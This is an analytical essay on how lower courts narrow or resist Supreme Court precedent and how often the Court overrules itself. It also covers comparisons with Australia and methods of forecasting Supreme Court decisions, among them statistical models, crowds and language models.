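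Some appeals judges started counting the justices' votes against Lemon. In 2019 four justices criticized it in an opinion upholding a cross on public land, and two others rejected it in separate opinions. The Eleventh Circuit counted these six and concluded that Lemon no longer applied to religious displays. The Third and Seventh Circuits reasoned in much the same way. The Court confirmed their conclusion in 2022, but the method is unreliable. In 1993 Scalia had already counted at least five sitting justices against Lemon, 29 years before the Court abandoned it.

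The Chevron figures are harder to interpret. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under Chevron in 2016 and overruled it in 2024. Bradley and Grove suggest that the decline from about 2021 happened partly because the government seemed to be invoking the doctrine less often. If so, some of the decline reflects what lawyers argued rather than how judges treated the precedent.

### What coding and before-and-after comparisons miss

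Coding whether a court applied a doctrine is more informative than counting citations, but it can miss the subtlest ways of avoiding a precedent. Bradley and Grove's search for Lemon cases required the word "lemon" in the opinion, so it could not find religion cases in which the judges never mentioned the test. The code also doesn't show whether a court applied the test faithfully or grudgingly. In 2020, for example, the Seventh Circuit applied Lemon and rejected the claim of a county employee who said she had been pressured to attend a funeral at a church.

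The samples are also small. The Lemon sample averages fewer than two decisions a year. Even if the 58 or so Chevron decisions had been split evenly between panels with Republican and Democratic majorities, the study would probably have missed a gap between the two groups smaller than about 35 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that party made no difference. Bradley and Grove could also easily have missed a change as large as the 13-point drop in compliance that Westerland and colleagues found after the Supreme Court's ideology shifted.

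Comparing results before and after a signal has a different weakness, which is that results can change for reasons other than how judges read the precedent. For example, the number of Bivens appeals rose sharply in the mid-1990s as the share of successful claims fell. If many of the new claims were weak, the success rate would have fallen even if judges read the precedent as before. Courts also often dismissed these claims on other grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding how far Bivens reached.

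The change was clearer after 2017, but lower courts weren't necessarily the ones narrowing Bivens. In Ziglar v. Abbasi (2017), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a claim differed in any meaningful way from the three it had allowed and, if so, to look for reasons to reject it. The Third Circuit had twice let a prisoner sue officials he said had fired him from a prison job for complaining, but in 2020 it rejected the same claim because of Ziglar. Comparing only the results would make the court appear to be retreating from Bivens, although it was following the newer precedent.

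### Eighty years of district court opinions

Citation records cover far more time. For *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, Neal Devins and David Klein drew 200 district court decisions at random from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012. They used the labels in Shepard's Citations to see how judges treated precedents from the Supreme Court and their own circuit's court of appeals. They counted a precedent as resisted if the judge distinguished, limited, criticized or questioned it, and they excluded neutral citations.

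| Year | Circuit precedents resisted | Share | Supreme Court precedents resisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 8 of 18 | 44% | 35 of 58 | 60% |
| 1962 | 13 of 19 | 68% | 25 of 49 | 51% |
| 1982 | 14 of 37 | 38% | 18 of 58 | 31% |
| 1992 | 21 of 77 | 27% | 19 of 86 | 22% |
| 2012 | 10 of 167 | 6% | 7 of 92 | 8% |

The decline in resistance to circuit precedents persisted when Devins and Klein controlled for the precedent's age, the type of case, the court's workload and whether presidents of different parties had appointed the judge and the earlier panel. Appeals courts' resistance to Supreme Court precedents followed a similar pattern, falling steeply from the 1970s.

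District judges resisted eight circuit precedents in 200 opinions in 1932 and ten in 200 opinions in 2012. The share they resisted fell sharply because they followed only ten in 1932 but 157 in 2012. They still drew distinctions between their cases and circuit precedents, but they cited many more circuit precedents as authority. Resistance to Supreme Court precedents did become rarer, falling from 35 instances to seven.

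Devins and Klein suggest several causes. Keyword searches make it easy to find a helpful sentence without reading the whole case, and young law clerks who draft opinions may hesitate to challenge a higher court. Judges have more cases and less time for each. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has also repeatedly told lower courts to leave overruling to the justices, even when a precedent seems to rest on reasons the Court has since rejected.

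Both studies suggest that lower courts now seldom say a higher court's precedent doesn't bind them. The studies can't show how often lower courts avoid a precedent without citing it, because Shepard's Citations labels only the cases an opinion cites. Its "distinguished" label covers both narrowing and honest distinctions, so the fall in resistance could reflect a decline in either or both.

### Repairing a bad rule or hiding disobedience

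In *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, Re (2016) argues that it is usually legitimate for a lower court to narrow a precedent if it adopts a reasonable reading, even one that is not the most persuasive. A lower court may see that a rule has become obsolete long before the Supreme Court returns to it. The phone search cases support his argument. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and it criticized courts that had applied the 1973 rule mechanically. A lawyer who had relied on the plain wording of that rule would have predicted the wrong outcome.

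Justices can also learn from resistance in the lower courts that a rule is working badly. In Schwinn (1967), the Supreme Court adopted a strict antitrust rule against manufacturers who restrict where and to whom dealers may resell their goods. By Devins and Klein's count, lower courts distinguished Schwinn 35 times and followed it 23 times before the Court abandoned the rule ten years later. The Court mentioned the lower courts' efforts to limit the rule when it abandoned it, although Devins and Klein accept that it might have changed course anyway.

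Barry Friedman, one of the critics of the dissenting-votes test, calls the Supreme Court's own narrowing of precedent "stealth overruling" and argues that it lets the justices change the law without the public noticing. Re replies that dissenting justices expose the narrowing. In Ledbetter v. Goodyear (2007), the Court arguably narrowed an earlier ruling on pay discrimination, and Justice Ginsburg's dissent helped persuade Congress to change the statute. Re's reply is less convincing for lower courts, because their dissents rarely attract such attention and the Supreme Court seldom reviews their decisions.

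Bradley and Grove think that lower courts should always try to give a precedent its best reading. They would let judges consider later majority decisions that criticize or narrow it, but not separate opinions, the Supreme Court's silence, or changes in its methods or in related areas of law. Re would let lower courts use less formal signals, such as orders suspending a ruling, to resolve ambiguities in a precedent, but not to override a clear one. Signals can be misleading. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld an old rule that a state may require companies to accept being sued there as a condition of doing business, even though many later decisions had seemed to undermine it.

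Judges can also disagree about whether they are narrowing a precedent or following the decisions that narrowed it. In 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel let President Trump remove members of two federal boards despite Humphrey's Executor (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld limits on such removals. Judge Millett objected that judges should not be "jurisprudential weather forecasters". The full court reversed the panel, but the Supreme Court then let the removals stand while the case continued. Judge Walker, from the panel majority, said the judges disagreed only about how broadly to read the precedent.

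Re's argument implies that narrowing does little harm to predictability when a precedent is unclear, because people already know not to rely on it heavily. That seems right, but they still have to guess how their own judge will resolve the ambiguity. Devins and Klein describe the predictability that comes from uncritical deference as somewhat crude. People learn that conduct a court has already condemned is risky, but not how far the rule extends. A judge who openly explains why a precedent doesn't fit gives them more guidance than one who silently avoids it.

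Narrowing also harms predictability less when courts do it the same way, but two circuits have read Bivens differently. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit by a man who said a federal agent had threatened to shoot him in a parking lot, stressing that the agents in Bivens had searched a man's home and handcuffed him in front of his family. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit let a man sue an agent who he said had punched him in a hotel lobby, and dismissed the difference between a hotel and a home as trivial. Both courts applied the test from Ziglar. The Seventh Circuit read Bivens more generously even though the Supreme Court had restricted it further by then. A lawyer in either circuit now has a fairly good idea of what the local judges will do, but could not have learned it from Bivens or Ziglar alone.

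## Counting overruled precedents and asking whether case law settles

Overrulings are the easiest departures from precedent to count because courts usually announce them, while lawyers can argue for years about whether a court has narrowed a precedent. In May 2025 Chief Justice Roberts told an audience at Georgetown University that people misunderstand how often his Court overrules precedent, and put the average at fewer than two a year. Fritze, in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*, accepts the number but objects that it leaves out precedents the Court has gutted without overruling them.

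### What counts as an overruling

The official list of overruled Supreme Court decisions is a table in the Constitution Annotated, published by the Library of Congress. The Library includes a case if a majority of the justices said they were overruling it or used "functionally equivalent" language. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), an earlier edition of the table, warned that sometimes "the overruling must be deduced from the principles of related cases", so readers could disagree about which cases belong on the list. The other main source is Spaeth's Supreme Court Database, whose coders record whether each decision altered a precedent.

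*The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* (Epstein, Landes and Liptak, 2015) compared the two lists with the labels in Shepard's Citations and found disagreements. The official table omitted a 1911 antitrust decision that the Court explicitly overruled in Leegin (2007). It did list a 1968 school case as overruled in another 2007 decision, although only the dissenters had cited that case. In McDonald v. Chicago (2010), which extended the right to keep a handgun to states and cities, both lists counted three precedents as overruled, but Shepard's labeled them only "explained."

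The justices also disagree about which precedents the Court has overruled. Justice Alito wrote that in Arizona v. Gant (2009) the Court had abandoned a 28-year-old rule about car searches. Justice Stevens, who wrote Gant, replied that it had not overruled anything. The Library also lists Korematsu, the 1944 decision upholding the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, because the majority in Trump v. Hawaii (2018) called it gravely wrong. But the same majority said Korematsu had nothing to do with the case before it. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* treats the listing as open to dispute.

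Whichever list one uses, overruling is rare. The size of the share depends mostly on the denominator.

| What the share measures | Period | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that overruled a precedent, out of all decisions | Founding to 2024 term | 236 of 29,202 | 0.8% |
| Decisions that overruled a precedent, out of all decisions | 2005 to 2024 terms | 21 of 1,471 | 1.4% |
| Precedents overruled, out of those under attack | 2005 to 2013 terms | 22 of 558 | 3.9% |
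| Precedents departed from, out of those under attack | 2005 to 2013 terms | 154 of 558 | 27.6% |

The counts of all decisions come from Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, which relies on the Library's list. One decision can overrule several precedents, as Dobbs did with Roe and Casey, so the 236 decisions overruled about 290 precedents, or 1 percent of all the Court's decisions. Many of the other 99 percent still stand only because nobody uses them. Epstein and colleagues cite research finding that courts never cite 80 percent of the Court's decisions once they are 20 years old. They guess that the Roberts Court inherited about 4,000 precedents that still mattered.

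To find attacked precedents, Epstein and colleagues searched the briefs in 628 argued cases. In 46 percent of the cases, someone asked the Court to abandon a precedent or accused the other side of asking. Because 236 of the 558 attacks were only accusations, the risk of overruling when someone directly asks for it is probably higher than 3.9 percent. The 27.6 percent figure is probably too high, because it includes precedents that the Court honestly distinguished.

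### Rates under successive Courts

Jonathan Adler, a law professor, has argued for years that the Roberts Court overrules precedent less than its predecessors. The table combines his figures in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Notes on "The Restrained Roberts Court"* with Adam Feldman's counts of argued cases, which Howe reports in *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court*.

| Chief justice | Precedents overruled per term | Overruling decisions per term | Argued cases decided per term | Overruling decisions per 100 argued cases |
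|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, 1953–1969 | 4.3 | 3.0 | Not in Feldman's count | |
| Burger, 1969–1986 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 131.5 | 2.3 |
| Rehnquist, 1986–2005 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 94.8 | 2.3 |
| Roberts, first 17 terms | 1.5 | 1.1 | 65.6 | 1.7 |

Overruling decisions per term fell by 63 percent between the Burger and Roberts Courts, but much of that drop came from a shrinking docket. Overruling decisions per argued case fell by 27 percent.

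Commentators also disagree about whether the Supreme Court has recently been overruling precedents more often. Adler (2025), in *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)*, found that the rate was slightly lower after 2020, when Justice Barrett gave conservatives a sixth vote, than before. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge quoted in Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court’s 2025-26 term*, says that the rate has risen since Justice Kavanaugh replaced Justice Kennedy in 2018. A 2024 study described in Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) seems to support her, with 2.2 precedents overruled per term from 2017 to 2024 against 1.6 for the Roberts Court as a whole. These findings can all be right because the Court overruled an unusual number of precedents between 2018 and 2020. A comparison that starts in 2017 counts those cases in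 the later period, while one that starts in 2020 counts most of them in the earlier period. The Court overrules only one or two precedents a year, so moving the start date by three terms is enough to reverse the finding.

The direction of the Court's overrulings has changed more clearly than their number. While Kennedy held the deciding vote, overrulings moved the law both left and right. Adler found that since Barrett joined the Court, every overruling that can be classified as left or right has moved the law to the right.

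### Slaughter and Callais

In June 2026 the Court held six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision expressly overruled Humphrey's Executor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, so any list of overruling decisions should include Slaughter. It should also include NRSC v. FEC, which overruled a 2001 decision upholding limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates.

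Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases that the Court decided by written opinion that term. Two overrulings in 57 cases is 3.5 percent, more than twice the Roberts Court's average of 1.4 percent. But at that average rate, about one in five terms of that size would have two or more overrulings, so this is no evidence of a new trend.

Louisiana v. Callais is harder to classify. The Voting Rights Act lets minority voters challenge election districts, and in Thornburg v. Gingles (1986) the Court set out how to judge such claims. In Allen v. Milligan (2023) the Court rejected Alabama's argument that a map drawn without regard to race could not violate the Act. In Callais six justices required voters to show a "strong inference" that the state had intentionally drawn its districts to disadvantage them. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that "we have not overruled Allen"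 and that the Court was only updating the Gingles framework. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had transformed the framework.

Under the Library's criterion, Callais should not count as an overruling, since the majority denied overruling anything and its language was hardly equivalent to doing so. The distinction matters little to a state drawing a map, because a legislature that followed Allen in 2023 would have planned for a test of effects and now faces something much closer to a test of intent. The chief justice's count of overrulings would miss this change. *John Roberts* (Morrison, 2026) goes to the other extreme by including presidential immunity from prosecution among ten areas in which the Roberts Court overturned the law, though Morrison concedes there was no earlier decision to overrule.

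Slaughter was easy to predict, although a lawyer who had read only Humphrey's Executor, the 90-year-old precedent it contradicted, would have got the case wrong. The justices had let President Trump's removals of other officials stand in 2025, and Adler wrote that October that observers expected the Court to overrule the precedent.

Roberts wrote in Slaughter that Humphrey's Executor was a source of "indeterminacy and unpredictability". The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) blames the Court, which had been cutting the precedent back since 2010. The critics have the stronger argument. The 1935 opinion's description of the commission's powers as "quasi-legislative" was never very clear, but people knew for 75 years that Congress could protect members of bodies like the commission from removal, until the later decisions put that in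 doubt.

Overruling did not remove the doubt either. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by analogy with the early national banks. Morrison thinks it is still uncertain whether the Federal Election Commission keeps its protection, and he sees the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims as at risk.

### Which precedents the Court gives up

In *Stare Indecisis* (1995), Saul Brenner and Harold Spaeth examined the precedents that the Court altered between 1946 and 1992. Like four other studies, theirs found that a disproportionate share were constitutional, which is consistent with the justices' own statements that constitutional precedents bind them less. But a study limited to overruled precedents can't show how they differ from those that survived similar challenges.

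James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford compared the two groups in 2001, using the 1946 to 1995 terms. Their method resembles a medical survival study, which estimates how each characteristic changes a patient's risk of dying in a given year. They summarize the results in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*. A precedent's risk of being overruled was higher if the current Court was ideologically distant from it, if the Court had already treated it negatively, if it had been decided by the smallest possible majority, and if justices had written separate concurring opinions in the original case.

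Epstein and colleagues object that this design treats every precedent as a candidate for overruling in every case, although the Court rarely overrules one unless asked to. Some of the predictors may therefore identify the precedents that lawyers attack. Epstein and colleagues' own study covers only attacked precedents and finds a different set of predictors.

The clearest predictor was criticism from other judges, measured as the share of citations to a precedent that Shepard's labeled negative in the year before the Court's decision. With everything else typical, the estimated chance that the Court would depart from a precedent was 22 percent when no citations were negative and 90 percent when 89 percent were, the highest share in the data. An earlier attack on the same precedent raised the estimated chance from 36 to 52 percent, and three concurring opinions in the original case raised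 it from 32 to 44 percent.

Neither a precedent's age nor a one-vote majority reliably affected its chance of being overruled. Older precedents have more people relying on them but are also more likely to be obsolete, so the two effects may cancel out. Greater ideological distance went with more overruling, as Spriggs and Hansford had found, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that ideology doesn't matter, because the model had to estimate the effects of 15 factors from 22 overrulings, and the sitting Court's ideological position hardly varied while Kennedy was the median justice throughout.

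The Court formally overruled 4.4 percent of the constitutional precedents under attack and 3.4 percent of the others, a gap too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. It departed from 31 percent of the constitutional precedents and 23 percent of the others, but the difference was significant in only one of the two regressions that controlled for other factors. Epstein and colleagues explain why the rates might be similar even if the justices do treat constitutional precedents as weaker. Lawyers who believe the doctrine will attack constitutional precedents more readily, including some the Court is unlikely to abandon, until the success rates even out.

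The doctrine that constitutional precedents bind the Court less strongly than statutory ones is newer than the justices usually suggest. Strang and Poole (2008), in *The Historical (In)Accuracy of the Brandeis Dichotomy*, trace it to a 1932 dissent by Justice Brandeis. They reviewed the cases he cited as evidence of the Court's traditional practice and concluded that the earlier Court had not made this distinction.

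These patterns may not last. Epstein and colleagues estimated that the Court had a 14 percent chance of departing from an otherwise typical challenged precedent if Justice Kennedy had written it, and a 36 percent chance if another justice had. They suspected that the justices were reluctant to offend the colleague whose vote they most often needed. Kennedy retired in 2018, and in 2022 the Court overruled Casey, whose main opinion he had written with Justices O'Connor and Souter.

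The Court's own criteria are little help in predicting overrulings. In Dobbs, Alito considered the nature of the earlier error, poor reasoning, unworkable rules, the effect on other areas of law and how far people had relied on the precedent. The Congressional Research Service considers overrulings difficult to predict, partly because the justices have never said how they weigh such factors. Slaughter was predictable from earlier votes and narrowing decisions, and the strongest statistical predictor is what lower courts have written about the precedent. All of this information is public before the Court rules.

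### One overruling and many disputes

Counting overruled precedents gives each one the same weight, even though some govern far more disputes than others. In a hypothetical court with 1,000 precedents in use, ten might each govern 5,000 disputes a year, and the other 990 might govern ten each. If the court overruled one of the ten important precedents, it would overrule only 0.1 percent of its precedents but change the rule for about 8 percent of all disputes.

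Researchers have tried to account for an overruling's importance by checking whether it made the front page of The New York Times. According to Wake Up To Politics, 41 percent of the Roberts Court's overrulings did, about the same share as under Rehnquist and below the Warren Court's 61 percent. But newspaper coverage is a poor measure of how many people a ruling affects. Janus v. AFSCME (2018), which barred unions from charging fees to public employees who decline to join, upset laws in 22 states and, according to Kagan's dissent, thousands of contracts covering millions of workers.

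Dobbs is the most striking case. It overruled Roe after 49 years, even though Roe had survived a direct challenge in Casey, and by the end of 2022 about a dozen states were enforcing bans on nearly all abortions. Dobbs also moved the legal question to state courts, which had few precedents of their own to follow. In January 2023 the South Carolina Supreme Court voted three to two to strike down a ban on abortions after about six weeks. The justice who wrote the lead opinion then retired, the legislature passed a nearly identical law, and in August the court upheld it by four to one.

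In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) the Court overruled Chevron, a precedent judges had applied to disputes with federal agencies for 40 years. The decision changed the method for every new dispute about an unclear statute. But Roberts said for the majority that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions remained good law, so a company that had lost under Chevron could not simply reopen the question. Morrison therefore overstates the effect in writing that the decision overruled the thousands of cases that had relied on Chevron.

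Roberts also argued that nobody could have relied much on Chevron, because the Court had tinkered with it constantly and then stopped using it. This is a fair description, and it implies that Chevron had become a poor guide years before the Court overruled it. Anyone who counts a precedent as stable until it is overruled will therefore date the uncertainty too late.

### Overruling in Australia

Partisan appointments may explain part of this pattern. The High Court of Australia is a useful comparison because it also has the power to depart from its own decisions, and it has seven justices. Since John v Federal Commissioner of Taxation (1989), it has considered factors that resemble the American ones: whether the earlier decision rested on a principle worked out over several cases, whether the majority agreed on its reasons, whether the decision has caused inconvenience, and whether people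 have acted on it.

In 2004 Australia's High Court ruled four to three in Al-Kateb v Godwin that the government could indefinitely detain non-citizens whom it was unable to deport. In 2023 the court unanimously overruled that decision, and the government had to release about 150 people. American overrulings tend to be closer. Law360's *Precedent and the Roberts Court in 4 Charts* quotes Spriggs's estimate that 71 percent of the Roberts Court's overrulings up to then had been five to four, compared with 31 percent under Rehnquist. A rule adopted by a unanimous overruling is less likely to be overturned after the next appointment.

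Who sits on the court matters in Australia as well. After two justices from the four-to-three majority in Love v Commonwealth (2020) retired, the government asked the High Court to overrule that decision, which protects Aboriginal non-citizens from deportation. The court heard argument, but a new government dropped the case in 2022 before the court ruled.

Overruling can also make the law easier to predict. The Australian constitution says that trade between the states shall be "absolutely free", and judges had disagreed about the phrase in more than a hundred cases. In Cole v Whitfield (1988) the High Court unanimously abandoned the old approaches and held that the clause forbids only protectionist discrimination. Since then it has needed to decide only a few disputes about the clause.

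### Whether state courts settled on one rule

The law may fail to settle even if no court overrules anything. Economists have a theory of why it should settle. Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued in 1977 that people have more reason to litigate over inefficient rules than efficient ones, so courts will revisit those rules more often until a better one lasts. Richard Posner had argued on other grounds that judge-made law tends towards efficiency.

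Posner later helped test whether this happens. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Anthony Niblett, Posner and Andrei Shleifer followed the economic loss rule, under which a person who has suffered only financial harm generally can't sue for negligence and must rely on a contract. For example, if a building's foundations are badly designed and the only harm is the cost of repair, a buyer who had no contract with the architect may recover nothing. The rule suits the test because it is commercial, draws little political interest and is mostly the work of judges. They traced how courts applied the rule and its exceptions in 461 state appellate decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005.

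The law did not settle on a stable rule in those 35 years, and it developed differently in different states. Differences between states are compatible with strictly following precedent, because Ohio's decisions don't bind judges in Texas. The failure to settle is a bigger problem for anyone who expects a growing stock of cases to make the next one easier to predict. The claims plaintiffs chose to bring, the parties' relative economic power, and federal decisions that did not bind the state courts all influenced how the law developed. Once a court recognizes an exception, lawyers have an incentive to describe later cases so that they fit it.

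The sample consists of appeals, which overrepresent the unsettled parts of the rule, but that bias can't easily explain why judges were still reshaping the rule after three decades of decisions.

Between 1987 and 2013, the Florida Supreme Court widened the economic loss rule and then returned it roughly to its original scope. In 1987 the court extended the rule beyond defective products, to a business's claim against a telephone company that had mishandled its listing. In 1999 it held that the rule did not stop a home buyer from suing the engineers who had inspected his house. In 2013 it confined the rule to defective products again and withdrew its earlier decisions to the extent that they had gone further.

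## Forecasting case outcomes and scoring the forecasts

A court can be easy to predict even when it abandons an old precedent, as in Slaughter. Researchers can measure predictability by forecasting a court's rulings and counting how many forecasts come true, without first settling how faithfully the court follows precedent. The score means little unless readers know what information the forecaster had and how well an uninformed guess would have done.

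### How to score a forecast

A fair test uses only cases decided after those the forecaster learned from. Many studies instead set aside a random share of their cases for testing. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) explains that this inflates accuracy because cases from the same term share influences, such as relations among the justices and the government's attitude to the Court. A model trained on half of a term's cases has therefore already learned something about the rest.

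Testing language models requires extra care because their training data may include the rulings. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models the facts and the main legal question in 110 Supreme Court cases, all decided by June 2025. The models' answers matched the majority's about 91 percent of the time. No published forecasting model does nearly that well on undecided cases, so the models were probably recalling many of the results. When the researchers added a profile of one justice's legal philosophy and asked how that justice had answered the question, the models were right for 83 percent of the justices who wrote majority opinions but only 41 percent of those who wrote dissents, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

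A forecasting method also has to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as always guessing "reverse." The Supreme Court often takes a case because it suspects the lower court was wrong, so that rule would have been right in 73 percent of cases in the 2024 term. It would have been right in only about 40 percent of cases between 1816 and 2015, because the Court usually affirmed for most of its history.

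Forecasts of individual votes and forecasts of case outcomes need separate scores. A forecaster can get eight of nine votes right and still name the wrong winner if the ninth vote was decisive. A forecaster who predicts a unanimous reversal will name the right winner in a five-to-four reversal despite getting four votes wrong.

Calibration matters to anyone deciding whether to settle. A lawyer who gives a 70 percent chance of winning in many cases is well calibrated if clients win about 70 percent of them. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

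Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on the justices' votes in the 2024 term. He compares this with 0.35, the score of someone certain that every vote will be to reverse. That comparison is too easy, because someone who gave every vote a 65 percent chance of being a reversal, the actual share, would have scored 0.23. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one case from another. The model did better than this forecaster too, but by a much smaller margin.

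### The record on the Supreme Court

The best-known contest took place in the Supreme Court's 2002 term. Epstein (2004), in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, recounts how two political scientists and two legal academics, including Theodore Ruger, set out to forecast every vote and outcome. The political scientists built their model on the assumption that decisions depend largely on politics and case facts. It had a separate classification tree for each justice, a sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. The first question in Justice O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction. If it had, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse.

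The trees used only six facts about each case, which were the circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling, and whether the petitioner (the party that asked the Court to hear the case) made a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields, before oral argument. The trees and the experts each predicted 67 to 68 percent of individual votes correctly. But the trees got 75 percent of the cases right and the experts 59 percent, so the experts must have been wrong more often about the votes that decided cases. Letting the experts on each case vote on the outcome raised their score to 66 percent.

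Ruger and his colleagues could use a small model partly because the same nine justices had sat together since 1994. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted a method that would work for any group of justices. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Its inputs included the case's history, each justice's past rate of voting to reverse, and how far the justice's usual ideological direction was from that of the lower court's ruling. They retrained the forest for each term and used it to predict the next, from 1816 to 2015.

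The random forest model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of justices' votes. The baseline, which guessed the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, got 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes right. The researchers chose ten terms because hindsight showed that this was close to the best window, which made the baseline harder to beat. Over the last century of the data, the model beat the baseline by nearly five percentage points, but its advantage faded under Chief Justice Roberts.

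One of its inputs was the time that had passed since oral argument. Someone who updates a forecast every week can legitimately use this, because quick decisions are often unanimous, but a litigant leaving the courtroom doesn't have it. When Stiglitz reran the method on the 2024 term, it got 75 percent of cases right with that input. With only the facts known at argument, it got 73 percent, the same as always guessing "reverse".

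Crowds did better. On the website FantasySCOTUS, players predict how each justice will vote. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, in *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, analysed more than 600,000 of these predictions and found that a crowd could get 80.8 percent of cases right. They tried many ways of combining the predictions, so choosing a successful one may have raised that figure. The site's own totals vary from year to year. The crowd got 81 percent of cases right in the 2021 term and 75 percent in the next, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*. It got 83 percent and 76 percent in the next two terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025).

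Stiglitz fine-tuned an open language model, Llama 3.1, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. For each case he extracted information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, and excluded all commentary. The model estimates the chance that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation turns the nine estimates into a forecast for the case. The table compares this method with the others on the same term.

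| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's trees, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' forest, with time since argument | 68% | 75% |
| Katz and colleagues' forest, facts known at argument only | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | About 80% | 76% |

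The model's 82 percent accuracy means it was right in 46 of 56 cases, while always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 41. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted "affirm" in only nine cases, seven of them correctly, and "reverse" in the other 47. Tossing a coin in those nine cases would do at least as well about one time in eleven, so the model's lead over the baseline is promising but far from certain. The model beat the crowd by about four cases, but the crowd was clearly better at predicting votes. The crowd had an advantage, because players can read commentary and revise their forecasts until just before the decision.

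### The 2025–26 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on every case the Court heard and decided in the 2025–26 term. All four models came out before the term began, so their training data are unlikely to include the rulings. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. A model can get many votes right without any legal analysis by predicting that the three liberals will vote together and that the conservatives will too.

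The same tendency led the models to predict too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Stronger models released since then may be better at predicting such rulings.

The Economist built a tool called SCOTUSbot, which imitates each justice using that justice's votes, speeches and writings. In late May 2026, The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) published the tool's forecasts for several pending cases. It forecast that President Trump would lose Trump v. Cook, about removing a Federal Reserve governor, by 7–2 or 6–3, lose Trump v. Barbara, about ending birthright citizenship for some children, by 8–1, and win Slaughter. All three forecasts named the right winner, but the results in Cook and Barbara were evidently closer than predicted. News From The States reports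 that Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the liberals in Cook, and that Roberts and Barrett did so in Barbara while Kavanaugh took a position of his own. Three well-publicized cases are too few to score any forecaster.

Oral argument can also mislead forecasters. In Chatrie v. United States, police used a warrant to collect the location records of phones near a crime. Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that, after the argument, the Associated Press thought the justices were inclined to allow the practice and had not embraced Chatrie's challenge. But the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

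The baseline of always predicting reversal probably became less accurate that term too. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often than in previous terms. Lawyers interviewed for the article thought appeals judges were becoming better attuned to the conservative majority. If they are right, appeals judges have become better at predicting the justices' decisions, and the cases left for the Court to reverse may be harder to forecast.

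### Which inputs do the work

To measure how much oral argument helped prediction, Stiglitz trained a second version of his model without the transcripts. Accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent on votes and from 82 to 71 percent on cases, slightly less than always guessing "reverse" would achieve. The second version correctly predicted only three of the 15 affirmances.

The questions were much more informative for some justices than for others. Adding the transcripts raised accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly changed it for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without the transcripts, the model was right about Gorsuch only about 55 percent of the time. Chief Justice Roberts found years earlier, in a sample of 28 cases, that the side that received more questions lost 86 percent of the time. His figure has no baseline, so it doesn't show how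 many of those results a forecaster could have predicted without hearing the argument.

Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS for the 2024 term and is not a lawyer, also relied mainly on oral argument. He listened for friendly questions, because justices press both sides on their weak points but rarely help the side they will vote against. Under the site's scoring, he got about 98 percent of the votes right. He was the best of many players, but such a high score suggests that by the time the Court rules, the justices' votes are much more predictable than the algorithms' results imply.

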